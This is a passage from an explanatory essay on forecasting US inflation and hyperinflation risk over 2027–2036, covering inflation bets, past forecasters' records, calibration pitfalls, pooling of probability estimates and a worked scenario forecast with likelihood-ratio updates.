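Medlock told Quartz that his original offer was partly a joke. If hyperinflation came, the million dollars he owed would be worth little, so he risked little. For the same reason, anyone who bets on a currency's collapse and accepts payment in that currency stands to gain little by winning.

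Suppose the believer in hyperinflation risks S dollars to win W dollars, and prices have risen k-fold by the time of payment. The winnings are worth W/k in today's money, so the believer breaks even if the probability is:

p = S / (S + W/k)

For Murphy's bets, k was about 1.1 and the break-even probability was 52 percent instead of 50. The American Spectator's *Economist Bet Fail* objected that dollars are a bad stake for a bet on the dollar, but at 10 percent inflation the stake loses little of its value. In a hyperinflation it loses far more, and the choice of stake can change the implied odds completely. A reader of Econlib (2009) pointed out that Murphy also had an advantage in timing, because he would collect as soon as inflation reached 10 percent, while his opponents had to wait until the deadline.

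| Stakes | Assumption if hyperinflation occurs | Believer breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| $100 each | Prices have risen tenfold at payment | 91% |
| $100 each, adjusted for inflation | The loser can still pay | 50% |
| Equal amounts of gold | Gold buys twice as much as it otherwise would | 33% |
| Equal amounts of gold | Gold buys half as much | 67% |
| Skeptic pays $100 now, believer repays $150 in ten years, adjusted for inflation | Believer repays nothing | 15% |

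Paying a hyperinflation bet in gold protects the winner from receiving worthless dollars, but it also makes the bet depend on the value of gold. Two people who agree on the chance of hyperinflation may still want different odds because they disagree about what gold would buy afterwards. Bitcoin makes this problem worse, since its value might soar or might disappear along with the dollar's.

Smith and DeLong found a neater solution for a small bet. The loser had to buy a pizza dinner and pay the rest at the restaurant's current prices, in whatever money it then accepted. These terms adjust automatically for pizza inflation and would work even if Americans had stopped using dollars.

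Prepayment lets the believer spend the money while it still buys something. The table is based on the assumption that $100 could otherwise earn 2.5 percent a year above inflation and grow to $128 in today's money. The believer therefore breaks even if the chance of never having to repay is 1 − 128/150, or about 15 percent. The repayment has to rise with prices, because a flat $150 would be worth only $92 in today's money if inflation averaged 5 percent, and the believer would profit from ordinary inflation.

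Prepayment can't measure very small probabilities, because the skeptic also has to trust the believer to repay. A 1 percent chance of hyperinflation implies a repayment of $129.30, and a 0.3 percent chance implies $128.39. A slight doubt about whether the believer will be alive, solvent and honest in ten years would change the repayment by more than that 91-cent difference.

### The forecasts of 2021 and 2022

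The warnings of 2009 and 2010 made later ones easier to dismiss. From April 2021 the Fed's policy statements attributed the rise in inflation largely to "transitory" factors. There was no agreement on how long "transitory" meant, but Fed officials also published numerical forecasts. In June 2021 their median forecast for inflation in 2022 was 2.1 percent, on the index the Fed targets. Inflation that year was nearly 6 percent. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, said in November 2021 that it was time to retire the word "transitory".

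Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, warned in February 2021 that the government's stimulus plan could cause inflation of a kind not seen in a generation. In March he gave equal odds to three outcomes: inflation would accelerate, the Fed would prevent it by tightening policy enough to risk a recession, or the economy would grow fast without inflation. Inflation accelerated, and his forecast, though far from confident, was much better than the consensus. Under the log score, the penalty is 1.1 for giving the actual outcome a one-third chance and 3.0 for giving it a 5 percent chance.

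In July 2021, the economists Steve Hanke and John Greenwood argued in the Wall Street Journal that rapid growth in the money supply would push inflation to at least 6 percent, and perhaps 9 percent, by the end of the year. Inflation was 7.0 percent that December.

Fourteen months later, he used the same theory to make a forecast that proved badly wrong. Taylor (2022), in *Recession odds just skyrocketed up to 80%*, reports his view that the chance of a US recession was about 80 percent or higher, and that the recession would be severe if the money supply began to shrink. The money supply did shrink in 2023, but the economy grew by almost 3 percent that year and again in 2024.

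One failed forecast made at 80 percent odds proves little about Hanke, and many other forecasters also expected a recession. Economists in the Wall Street Journal's October 2022 survey put the chance of one within a year at 63 percent on average, and a Bloomberg Economics model put it at 100 percent. Hanke's two forecasts together are more informative about the theory. Very high money growth was a useful warning sign, but a fall in the money supply did not have the predicted effect on output.

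Some of these arguments are still unresolved. Because of inflation over the past five years, consumer prices need to rise by only about 3.9 percent a year until October 2031 for the whole decade to count as slow currency erosion.

### Venezuela, Argentina and the euro

Forecasters have done better at recognizing danger where inflation was already high, but not at predicting how high it would go. In July 2018 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) predicted that Venezuelan inflation would reach 1,000,000 percent by the end of the year. The opposition-led National Assembly later put it at about 1,700,000 percent, the central bank at 130,000 percent and Hanke at 80,000 percent. The forecast was too low by the Assembly's estimate and about twelve times too high by Hanke's. For 2019 the IMF predicted 10,000,000 percent, roughly a thousand times the central bank's eventual figure. Hyperinflation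 had begun before the IMF made either forecast, so neither shows that anyone could have predicted it years ahead.

A forecast for Argentina came closer to a real test. In *A Brief History of Hyperinflation in Argentina*, a working paper from the University of CEMA in Buenos Aires, Ocampo (2021) described a budget deficit of 8.5 percent of GDP, little access to credit and a money supply growing 80 percent a year. Inflation had averaged 45 percent since January 2019. Ocampo judged that without a change in policy, Argentina would probably enter a hyperinflation phase "in a not too distant future". He used Saboin-García's hyperinflation threshold of 500 percent a year. The university's version of the paper is marked as revised in December 2023, so he may have written or sharpened the forecast after 2021.

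Inflation then rose to 211 percent in 2023. Prices jumped 25.5 percent in December alone, a pace of more than 1,400 percent a year. Javier Milei became president that month and cut spending sharply, and inflation fell to 118 percent in 2024. Ocampo was right about the direction, but inflation never reached his threshold. His forecast can't be marked wrong, because policy did change and nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. A forecast of only "three-digit inflation" would have been right.

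Predictions that the euro would fail were well reasoned but wrong. Murphy recalls that Jeremy Rabkin, a law professor, bet Caplan in 2007 that the currency would collapse by the end of 2010. A reader of Murphy's post quotes Milton Friedman, who in 2000 expected different shocks to pull the member countries apart. The debt crisis that began in late 2009 looked much like what Friedman had described. The euro survived because governments and the European Central Bank did more to save it than the skeptics had expected, and no country has left.

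### Direction and timing in asset prices

On December 5, 1996, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Fed, asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had driven asset prices too high. Robert Shiller had briefed the Fed two days earlier and had concluded that July that long-run investors should probably stay out of shares for the next decade. The table shows what happened after their warnings and three of Shiller's later ones.

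| Warning | What happened next | Real price ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Shiller on shares, July 1996 | More than doubled by March 2000 | About 50% higher |
| Greenspan on shares, December 1996 | Doubled by March 2000 | About 50% higher |
| Shiller on shares, March 2000 | Peaked that month, then fell 49% | About 37% lower |
| Shiller on houses, 2005 | Peaked in 2006, then fell 27% | About 15% lower |
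| Shiller on shares, August 2014 | Rose for most of the decade | More than doubled |

Even at the bottom of the 2000–02 crash, which Greenspan is often credited with foreseeing, the S&P 500 was still above its level on the day he spoke. It did not close below that level until February 2009. He was right that shares could become overpriced and fall a long way, but anyone who sold on his warning would have waited twelve years to buy back more cheaply, and would have had only a few weeks to do it.

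Shiller's two successful predictions came within about a year of a peak, and the success of 2000 was partly due to when his book *Irrational Exuberance* happened to come out. He was more careful in 2014, when he wrote in the New York Times that valuations were high enough to worry about but could stay high for years, and that his ratio was never meant to show when to sell.

A warning with no date is also more likely to come true than it sounds. Five of the past ten decades included a fall of at least 40 percent in US shares. At that rate, someone who predicts such a crash "sooner or later" has about an even chance of being right within ten years and, if the decades are independent, a 75 percent chance within twenty.

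### Why these cases do not measure calibration

A success rate calculated from the cases above would say very little about how often people who warn of inflation are right, because journalists and opponents chose the cases after seeing how they turned out. Bloomberg's reporters contacted the signers of the 2010 letter because inflation had stayed low. The profile of Hanke in Taylor's article mentions that he predicted the fall of the Russian ruble in 1998, but not how many other currencies he expected to fall. People who forecast 2 percent inflation every year and were usually right don't appear.

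Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event may indicate poor judgment. They tested this partly on forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the Wall Street Journal's survey. The experts who had won by going against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long term, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*.

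Suppose ten out of a hundred forecasters predict inflation above 6 percent every year, and the other ninety never do. If inflation passes 6 percent in two years out of forty, the only forecasters who called those two years correctly are the ten who were wrong in the other thirty-eight.

Most of the predictions also lack the probability or the deadline that a calibration study needs.

The misses are not independent. The 2010 letter, Murphy's two bets and Smith's pizza bet all concerned US inflation in the same few years, so they count as roughly one failed forecast rather than four. Similarly, the Fed, most private economists and the bond market were all wrong about the same event, the rise in inflation in 2021–22.

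After 2009, bank reserves in the United States grew enormously without high inflation, as they had earlier in Japan. This is stronger evidence about whether reserve growth alone causes high inflation than about the reliability of the people who believed it would. A warning based only on the size of the central bank's balance sheet therefore deserves little weight, whoever makes it.

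## A worked ten-year forecast for the United States

A complete forecast for January 2027 to December 2036 needs a probability for each of the six outcomes defined earlier. The probabilities here illustrate the method and rest on judgment, so a careful forecaster with the same evidence could reach quite different ones.

The forecast starts from the consumer price index for December 2026, due in January. Slow currency erosion means that the index for December 2036 is at least 1.480 times as high, which is equivalent to ten years of 4 percent inflation. The thresholds for 3 percent and 1 percent are 1.344 and 1.105 times the starting index. The asset test compares average asset prices in 2036 with those in 2026.

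| Outcome | Probability | Reasonable range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperinflation | 0.5% | 0.1–2% | No cases in rich democracies, then doubled for US conditions |
| Slow currency erosion | 14% | 7–25% | Four estimates between 6 and 28 percent |
| Persistent asset inflation | 28% | 18–40% | 35 percent of the decades with inflation of 1 to under 4 percent |
| Moderate overshoot | 14% | 8–20% | Past errors of ten-year surveys |
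| Inflation near target | 37.5% | 25–50% | Past errors of ten-year surveys |
| Deflation or very low inflation | 6% | 2–12% | Japan's record and statistical models |

Each range shows how far a reasonable forecaster might move that one number. The probability for inflation near target looks low only because many decades with ordinary consumer inflation also meet the test for asset inflation and are counted there instead. If asset prices are ignored, consumer inflation has about a 58 percent chance of averaging between 1 and 3 percent.

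### Hyperinflation: 0.5 percent

The 25 rich democracies that borrow in their own currency had no hyperinflation in 75 years, which gives a Jeffreys estimate of 0.27 percent a decade. The next step is to adjust this estimate for the causes of hyperinflation, but only where the United States differs from the other 24 countries. Its debt is in dollars, it collects much of its income tax from paychecks, and it has no war on its own territory. Nearly all the other countries have similar strengths, so the estimate already reflects them, and lowering it further would count them twice.

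Two conditions set the United States apart. It has a deficit of about 6 percent of GDP without a recession, on top of a debt of 100 percent of GDP, and its president has publicly attacked the central bank. Doubling the odds once to account for both gives 0.53 percent, or about 0.5 percent. There is no data to justify choosing 2 over 1.5 or 4 as the multiplier. The forecast makes no adjustment for the dollar's use abroad, which could raise or lower the odds. Foreign demand lets the government borrow for longer, but foreigners could also sell a great many dollars in a panic.

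### How much a few decades of data can show

There is more data on slow erosion, but it covers only a few separate decades. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, worked out how wide a forecast's range should be when the forecast period is long compared with the available history.

There are about 270 quarterly US inflation figures from 1947 to 2014, but most of their movement is short-term and of little use for estimating the average over a decade. Müller and Watson therefore deliberately discard most of the data and forecast the next ten years from thirteen numbers: the overall average and twelve measures of the slow swings, which take roughly eleven years or longer to complete.

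The width of the forecast depends on how long a change in inflation lasts. If changes fade quickly, a past average taken over T years is a good guide to the next h years. The forecast interval is then:

past average ± t × s × √(1/T + 1/h)

Here s measures the long-run variability of inflation, and t, taken from Student's distribution, sets how often the interval should contain the result. With T at 68 years and s at 4 percentage points (an invented figure), the part multiplied by t is 1.35 points for a ten-year forecast and 0.94 points for a 25-year one. The longer forecast is more precise because years of high and low inflation have more time to cancel out.

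At the other extreme, every change is permanent and inflation wanders without returning to any average. The interval then centers on recent inflation and widens as the forecast gets longer. Thirteen numbers cannot settle which description is right, so Müller and Watson consider a range of possibilities, from changes that partly reverse themselves to changes that never fade, and weight each by how well it fits. They then widen the interval where necessary, so that it holds up even under the least convenient assumption. Before that last step, which barely affects the ten-year figures for US inflation, the intervals are:

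| Average over ten years, from data to 2014 | 67 percent interval | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer inflation, postwar data | 0.4 to 4.5% | −1.2 to 6.0% |
| US consumer inflation, longer record | −0.2 to 5.9% | −2.6 to 8.2% |
| Real US share returns, postwar data | 1.8 to 15.3% | −3.1 to 21.0% |
| Real US share returns, longer record | 0.7 to 13.2% | −3.9 to 18.4% |

The postwar data imply a 28 percent chance that inflation averages above 4 percent and an 11 percent chance that it averages below zero. Müller and Watson expected some readers to find these intervals too wide. They pointed out that Japan's inflation averaged below zero from 2003 to 2013, and that US option prices in 2011 implied similar probabilities, about 30 percent for high inflation and 15 percent for deflation. The option prices are weaker evidence than they appear, because they give risk-neutral probabilities,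 which overstate the risk of high inflation. US inflation then averaged about 3.0 percent over the ten years to the end of 2024, well inside the narrower interval.

One success doesn't prove much, but the method has also done well in a much larger test. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, applied six forecasting models to about 150 years of data on ten economic variables, including consumer inflation in 17 countries. They gave each model only the data available up to a given year, used it to produce a 68 percent interval, and checked how often the interval contained the later average. A simple model in which each year's figure depends on the previous year's was among the best for inflation and other series that tend to return to an average. In half of its tests, the ten-year intervals contained the result between 61 and 80 percent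 of the time. Müller and Watson's flexible version did about as well. Both were still tolerable at 25 years, but none of the six models was well calibrated at 50.

Each country supplied about 93 ten-year forecasts, but these overlap and cover only about ten separate decades. Wars and oil shocks also hit many countries at once, so the countries' results are not fully independent. The test is still far better than any available for surveys or option prices, whose ten-year records barely cover three decades.

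The method is also known to be less reliable when the economy's behavior changes. Müller and Watson imagined a forecaster in 1946 using the volatile growth figures of 1901–46 to predict average US growth per person over the next 46 years. The 67 percent interval would have been 0.1 to 3.7 percent a year. With the lower volatility of the postwar years, which the forecaster could not have known, it would have been 1.3 to 2.4 percent. Actual growth was 2.1 percent. Inflation forecasts have the same problem, since nobody knows whether the 1970s belong to a regime that has ended.

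### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

A forecaster with several estimates has to combine them. The simplest way is to average the probabilities. The main alternative is to turn each probability into odds, multiply the odds together, and take the nth root for n estimates:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, or log-odds. For estimates of 1 and 10 percent, averaging the probabilities gives 5.5 percent, while averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 3.2 percent.

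The gap between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds grows as one estimate gets closer to zero. Suppose one economist puts the chance of US hyperinflation at 0.01 percent and another puts it at 5 percent. Averaging the probabilities gives 2.5 percent, while averaging the log-odds gives 0.23 percent, about a tenth as much. If the first economist had said 0.0001 percent, the average probability would still be 2.5 percent, but the log-odds average would fall to 0.02 percent.

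*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, argues for the simple average. If one of several models is right and nobody knows which, the correct probability is the average of their probabilities. Averaging log-odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100 percent. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and three experts each give 50 percent to a different outcome and 25 percent to each of the other two. Averaging log-odds gives each outcome 32.5 percent, for a total of 97.5 percent. A forecaster can rescale the three figures to total 100 percent, but then the answer for one outcome depends on how many others the experts were asked about.

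The argument for averaging log-odds is that a simple average of probabilities barely reflects the view of a well-informed expert who is nearly certain. A reader of the essay gave the example of a lottery where nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The simple average is about 1 percent, which would make the ticket seem well worth buying. Another reader simulated experts who had seen the same stream of news up to different dates. Averaging log-odds worked better in the simulation because the more extreme forecasts usually came from experts with later news.

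Evidence from real forecasts mostly favors averaging log-odds, but it comes from ordinary questions. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presents a formula of this type and tests it on forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. Such formulas often raise the pooled odds to a power, which pushes the probability closer to 0 or 100 percent. A power of 1.5 turns a pooled 1 percent into 0.1 percent. Log-odds averages have also tended to beat simple averages on Metaculus questions, but in one comparison of several hundred questions, the forecasts ranged only from 1 to 99 percent. Tests with that range can't show which method better distinguishes 0.1 percent from 1 percent.

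Both averages are wrong when forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose two economists start from the 0.3 percent base rate, and each independently finds evidence that raises the estimate to 1 percent. Each finding multiplies the odds by about 3.4. Someone who learns of both should multiply the odds by 3.4 twice, which gives about 3.3 percent, higher than either economist's estimate. In practice, most economists read the same news, so such separate evidence is rare.

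For a tail risk, the choice of average should depend on why the estimates differ. If they come from rival models of the economy, averaging the probabilities ensures that the alarming model still affects the result. If one comes from somebody with no relevant knowledge, the forecaster should leave it out, because a careless answer can distort either average. In early 2026 the Philadelphia Fed (2026) asked firms in its region to forecast inflation over the next ten years. The median answer was 3.0 percent a year and the mean was 7.4 percent. If nine firms in ten had said 3 percent, the tenth would have had to say 47 percent to produce that mean.

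### Slow currency erosion: 14 percent

| Source | Chance of 4 percent or more for ten years |
|---|---|
| Past decades in rich countries, adjusted for current conditions | 16% |
| Müller and Watson's postwar interval | 28% |
| Option prices, corrected for risk | 9% |
| Professional surveys, widened for past errors | 6% |

The first figure is the middle of the 10 to 20 percent range from past decades, plus one percentage point for the market's reaction to the Treasury's bond buybacks. The option figure is midway between the 7 and 11 percent estimates based on Hilscher and colleagues' work. The survey figure is the middle of the 4 to 8 percent range.

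The average of the four probabilities is 14.75 percent, and the log-odds average is 12.8 percent. A forecast of 14 percent lies between them. The pooling method matters much less here than for hyperinflation because none of these estimates is close to zero.

Müller and Watson's estimate of 28 percent needs two corrections. Their model uses only past inflation, and accounting for the Fed's target and investors' expectations would lower the estimate. But their data end in 2014, when inflation was lower than it is now, and more recent figures would probably raise it. Nobody can say which correction is larger, so the estimate stays at 28 percent.

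The four sources are not independent. The first two both draw on the high inflation of the 1970s, and investors and professional forecasters both missed the inflation of 2021–22. The main disagreement is between the long historical record, at 22 percent on average, and current expectations, at 7.5 percent. Relying entirely on one or the other accounts for most of the range of 7 to 25 percent.

The table omits the Fed's own inflation projections because they add almost nothing. In *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless*, Steil and Schuster (2026) show that the median projection for two and three years ahead is almost always very close to 2 percent. They conclude that officials are reporting the inflation they want rather than the inflation they expect.

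### Splitting the rest by asset prices

This forecast puts the chance of very low inflation at 6 percent, giving some weight to Japan and to the models but more to the American record. Of the 21 country-decades in the G7 since 1990, three had average inflation clearly below 1 percent, all of them in Japan, though France and Italy came close in 2010–20. The United States has had no such decade since before the Second World War. Müller and Watson's interval implies a chance of about a quarter, and past errors in ten-year survey forecasts imply 8 to 15 percent. These models treat low and high inflation almost symmetrically, even though the United States starts the decade with inflation at 3.7 percent.

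That leaves a 79.5 percent chance that consumer inflation averages between 1 and 4 percent over the decade. Judging by earlier decades and today's high share prices, US shares have about a 30 percent chance of passing the asset test. Including house prices raises the chance that the test is met by a few points.

Müller and Watson's share-return intervals suggest a higher figure. The test requires a real price gain of about 4.1 percent a year, or a real return of roughly 5.3 percent with dividends. If the distributions are roughly bell-shaped, the chance of beating that return is about 60 percent based on the longer record and about 68 percent based on the postwar record. But these figures cover only the consumer-price part of the test, and the method doesn't account for how expensive shares already are. Only about a quarter of past years with comparably high valuations were followed by a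 boom that passed the test. Raising the pass rate slightly, to 35 percent, gives a 28 percent chance of persistent asset inflation (0.35 × 79.5).

The remaining 51.5 percent covers decades that fail the asset test. The ten-year survey distribution used earlier centers on 2.2 percent and allows for fat tails. Among decades with average inflation between 1 and 4 percent, it puts 21 percent at 3 percent or more. If the panel's forecast is half a point too low, as it may well be, that share rises to 33 percent. Applying the midpoint, 27 percent, to the remaining 51.5 percent gives a 14 percent chance of a moderate overshoot and leaves 37.5 percent for inflation near target. This assumes that an asset boom is equally likely above and below 3 percent inflation, which is probably not quite true, because high inflation has usually been bad for shares.

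### Multiplying steps

Another way to estimate the chance of hyperinflation is to list the steps that lead to it and multiply their probabilities. This makes the forecaster spell out a mechanism, but it can give a badly wrong answer.

The table uses invented but plausible figures for the next ten years. The first column gives the chance of each step considered alone, and the second gives its chance if the earlier steps have happened.

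| Step | Alone | Given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Investors refuse to lend on terms the government can afford | 15% | 15% |
| The Fed loses the power to refuse to buy government debt | 10% | 30% |
| The Fed creates money for the government without limit | 1.5% | 25% |
| Prices then rise by half in a month | – | 30% |

The probability of the last step must be conditional on the earlier steps, because its unconditional probability is the number the forecaster is trying to find. Multiplying the first column by that 30 percent gives 0.007 percent, or about one in 15,000. Multiplying the second column gives 0.34 percent, about fifty times as much.

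The first calculation is wrong because it multiplies the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent, when they are closely linked. A government that can't borrow has a strong incentive to take over its central bank, and a central bank under government control is unlikely to be able to limit money creation.

The second calculation is incomplete because it follows only one path. A president could also take control of the Fed without a fiscal crisis. With the figures in the table, the chance of that is 5.5 percent. If it led to unlimited money creation one time in twenty, and that led to hyperinflation 30 percent of the time, this path would add 0.08 percentage points. A war on US territory or a political breakdown has a 1 percent chance and might bring hyperinflation one time in ten, which would add another 0.1 points. The total chance of hyperinflation is then about 0.5 percent.

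This matches the base-rate estimate, but it isn't independent confirmation, because anyone who already has 0.5 percent in mind can find four plausible numbers that produce it. Lowering or raising all of the last three steps by a third, which would be hard to object to, puts the main path anywhere from 0.10 to 0.80 percent.

The method can also produce too high an estimate. A forecaster who keeps adding paths and gives each at least half a percent will soon reach 5 percent. A base rate protects against both mistakes because it already includes every path that history has taken, including ones a forecaster would not think to list. Steps are more useful for deciding what to watch. In the table, the power to refuse is the step where a crisis most affects what follows and where outsiders can see a change as it happens.

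### How the reference class changes the result

The hyperinflation forecast started from the closest reference class. Starting from a broader class requires a different adjustment, because the United States is safer than that class's average member.

| Reference class | Chance per decade | Multiply by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 rich democracies | 0.3% | 2 | 0.5% |
| The same, plus Argentina and Venezuela | 1.5% | 2/3 | 1.0% |
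| All countries without war or collapse | 2.0% | 1/3 | 0.7% |
| All countries | 4.2% | 1/5 | 0.8% |

The base rates differ by a factor of about 15, but the results differ by only a factor of 2. The results should be closer together than the base rates, because a forecaster who starts from a higher-risk group should make a larger reduction for American institutions. But part of the agreement is artificial, because the multipliers are judgments and a forecaster will be tempted to choose ones that lead to a familiar answer. A forecaster who made no adjustment would give the United States 4.2 percent, but would have to give Switzerland the same figure.

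For slow erosion, the choice of period matters more than the choice of countries. Replacing the 16 percent in the four-source average with other readings of the historical record gives:

| Historical record | Chance per decade | Four-source average |
|---|---|---|
| G7 since 1990, decades treated as independent | 2% | 11% |
| G7 since 1990, corrected for shared shocks | 8% | 13% |
| United States, ten-year periods since 1913 | 30% | 18% |
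| G7, 1950–90 | 50% | 23% |

*Combining forecasts*, a set of course notes on prediction, recommends averaging over several reference classes in this way, but warns against focusing too much on the arithmetic. In its example, careful averaging moved a forecast about a bestselling autobiography from 34 to 36 percent. A colleague noticed that autobiographies tend to stay near the top of the list for a while, gave a figure well above 50 percent, and was right. The equivalent question here is whether the Fed will still be free to raise rates in 2032, which more averaging can't answer.

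### A forecaster who expects fiscal dominance

Many people who predict a bad end for the dollar start by assuming fiscal dominance. Forecasting separately for decades with and without a spell of it shows how much this assumption matters. The first two columns are judgments, chosen so that a 20 percent chance of fiscal dominance reproduces the main forecast.

| Outcome | With fiscal dominance | Without | Main forecast (20% chance) | Pessimist (60% chance) |
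|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperinflation | 2% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Slow currency erosion | 42% | 7% | 14% | 28% |
| Persistent asset inflation | 20% | 30% | 28% | 24% |
| Moderate overshoot | 22% | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Inflation near target | 11.5% | 44% | 37.5% | 24.5% |
| Deflation or very low inflation | 2.5% | 6.9% | 6% | 4.3% |

Someone who thinks fiscal dominance is three times as likely as assumed here should double the forecast for slow erosion, to 28 percent, and more than double the forecast for hyperinflation, though only to slightly above 1 percent. Even someone certain of fiscal dominance should put the chance of hyperinflation at only 2 percent.

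To forecast 10 percent, a pessimist must also believe that fiscal dominance often turns into hyperinflation in a country like the United States. The clearest American example doesn't support this. The Fed held down interest on the government's debt from 1942 until 1951, and consumer prices rose by nearly 6 percent a year between 1941 and 1951. That would count as slow currency erosion, and monthly inflation never came near 50 percent. One example can't rule out something worse, particularly as the war ended and the deficit disappeared. The two camps therefore disagree mostly about what the government would do after it gained control of the Fed, and the size of today's deficit is weak evidence of that.

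### Revising the forecast

A forecast for 2036 should change as news arrives, and a likelihood ratio measures by how much. The ratio is the chance of seeing a signal if the outcome will happen, divided by the chance of seeing it if the outcome won't. Multiplying the current odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose that, with consumer inflation above 3 percent, the Fed promises to hold long-term Treasury yields below a ceiling. The chance of such a promise by the end of 2028 might be 20 percent if slow erosion is coming and 5 percent if it is not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. The probability of erosion is now 14 percent, so the odds are 14 to 86, or 0.163. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 0.651, or a probability of 39 percent.

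The table applies four possible signals, one at a time, to the forecasts of 14 percent for erosion and 0.5 percent for hyperinflation.

| Signal by the end of 2028 | Ratio for erosion | Erosion becomes | Ratio for hyperinflation | Hyperinflation becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed caps long-term yields with inflation above 3 percent | 4 | 39% | 6 | 2.9% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield passes 6 percent | 2.5 | 29% | 2.5 | 1.2% |
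| Expected inflation five to ten years ahead passes 3 percent | 3 | 33% | 3 | 1.5% |
| Consumer inflation for 2028 is below 2.5 percent | 0.3 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.3% |

The yield cap gets the highest ratios because it would mean that the Fed had put holding down the government's borrowing costs ahead of controlling inflation. The condition about inflation is essential because central banks also cap yields when inflation is too low, as Japan did with its ten-year yield from 2016 and Australia with its three-year yield from 2020. A similar American policy in a recession would be weak evidence of erosion.

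A 6 percent yield would be a surprise. *Wall Street Expectations for Treasury Yields* (Chinn, 2026) reports that forecasts for December 2027 in the Wall Street Journal's October survey ranged from 3.95 to 5.63 percent. But the Journal attributed the rise in yields since the summer to better growth as well as to inflation and worries about the government's finances. Yields driven up by growth would be good news for the budget, so the ratio is only 2.5.

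A forecaster can follow the third signal using the Cleveland Fed's *Inflation Expectations* (2026). It gives monthly estimates of average expected inflation over periods from one to 30 years, based on a model that combines market prices with surveys. The 5y5y rate can be calculated from the five-year and ten-year figures. This rate moves slowly, and a similar measure barely changed in 2021–22 while the tail risk was rising. A rise above 3 percent would therefore be a strong warning, but a rate that stayed at or below 3 percent would be only mildly reassuring.

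The last signal is the most likely of the four. The Philadelphia Fed's panel expects consumer inflation of 2.3 percent during 2028. A figure below 2.5 percent might have a 50 percent chance if erosion isn't coming and still a 15 percent chance if it is, since inflation can dip and then return, as it did in the 1970s. The ratio of these chances is closer to 1 for hyperinflation because its causes, such as a war or a political takeover of the Fed, could arise after 2028 with little earlier sign in prices.

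If the Fed capped yields, the combined probability of erosion and hyperinflation would rise from 14.5 percent to about 42 percent, so the probabilities of the other four outcomes would have to fall. Reducing them in proportion would leave about 19 percent for persistent asset inflation and 25 percent for inflation near target. A forecaster might then move a few points from inflation near target to a moderate overshoot, which is more consistent with a yield cap.

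The absence of a signal is also evidence, though usually weak. If there is no yield cap by the end of 2028, the likelihood ratio is 80/95, or 0.84, and the chance of erosion falls only from 14 to 12 percent.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios for related signals counts some of the same evidence twice. If the ten-year yield passed 6 percent and long-run expected inflation passed 3 percent, multiplying their ratios of 2.5 and 3 would raise the chance of erosion to 55 percent. But higher expected inflation is one of the main reasons yields rise, so the second signal would mostly repeat the first. If its ratio were only 1.5 once yields had already risen, the chance of erosion would be 38 percent.
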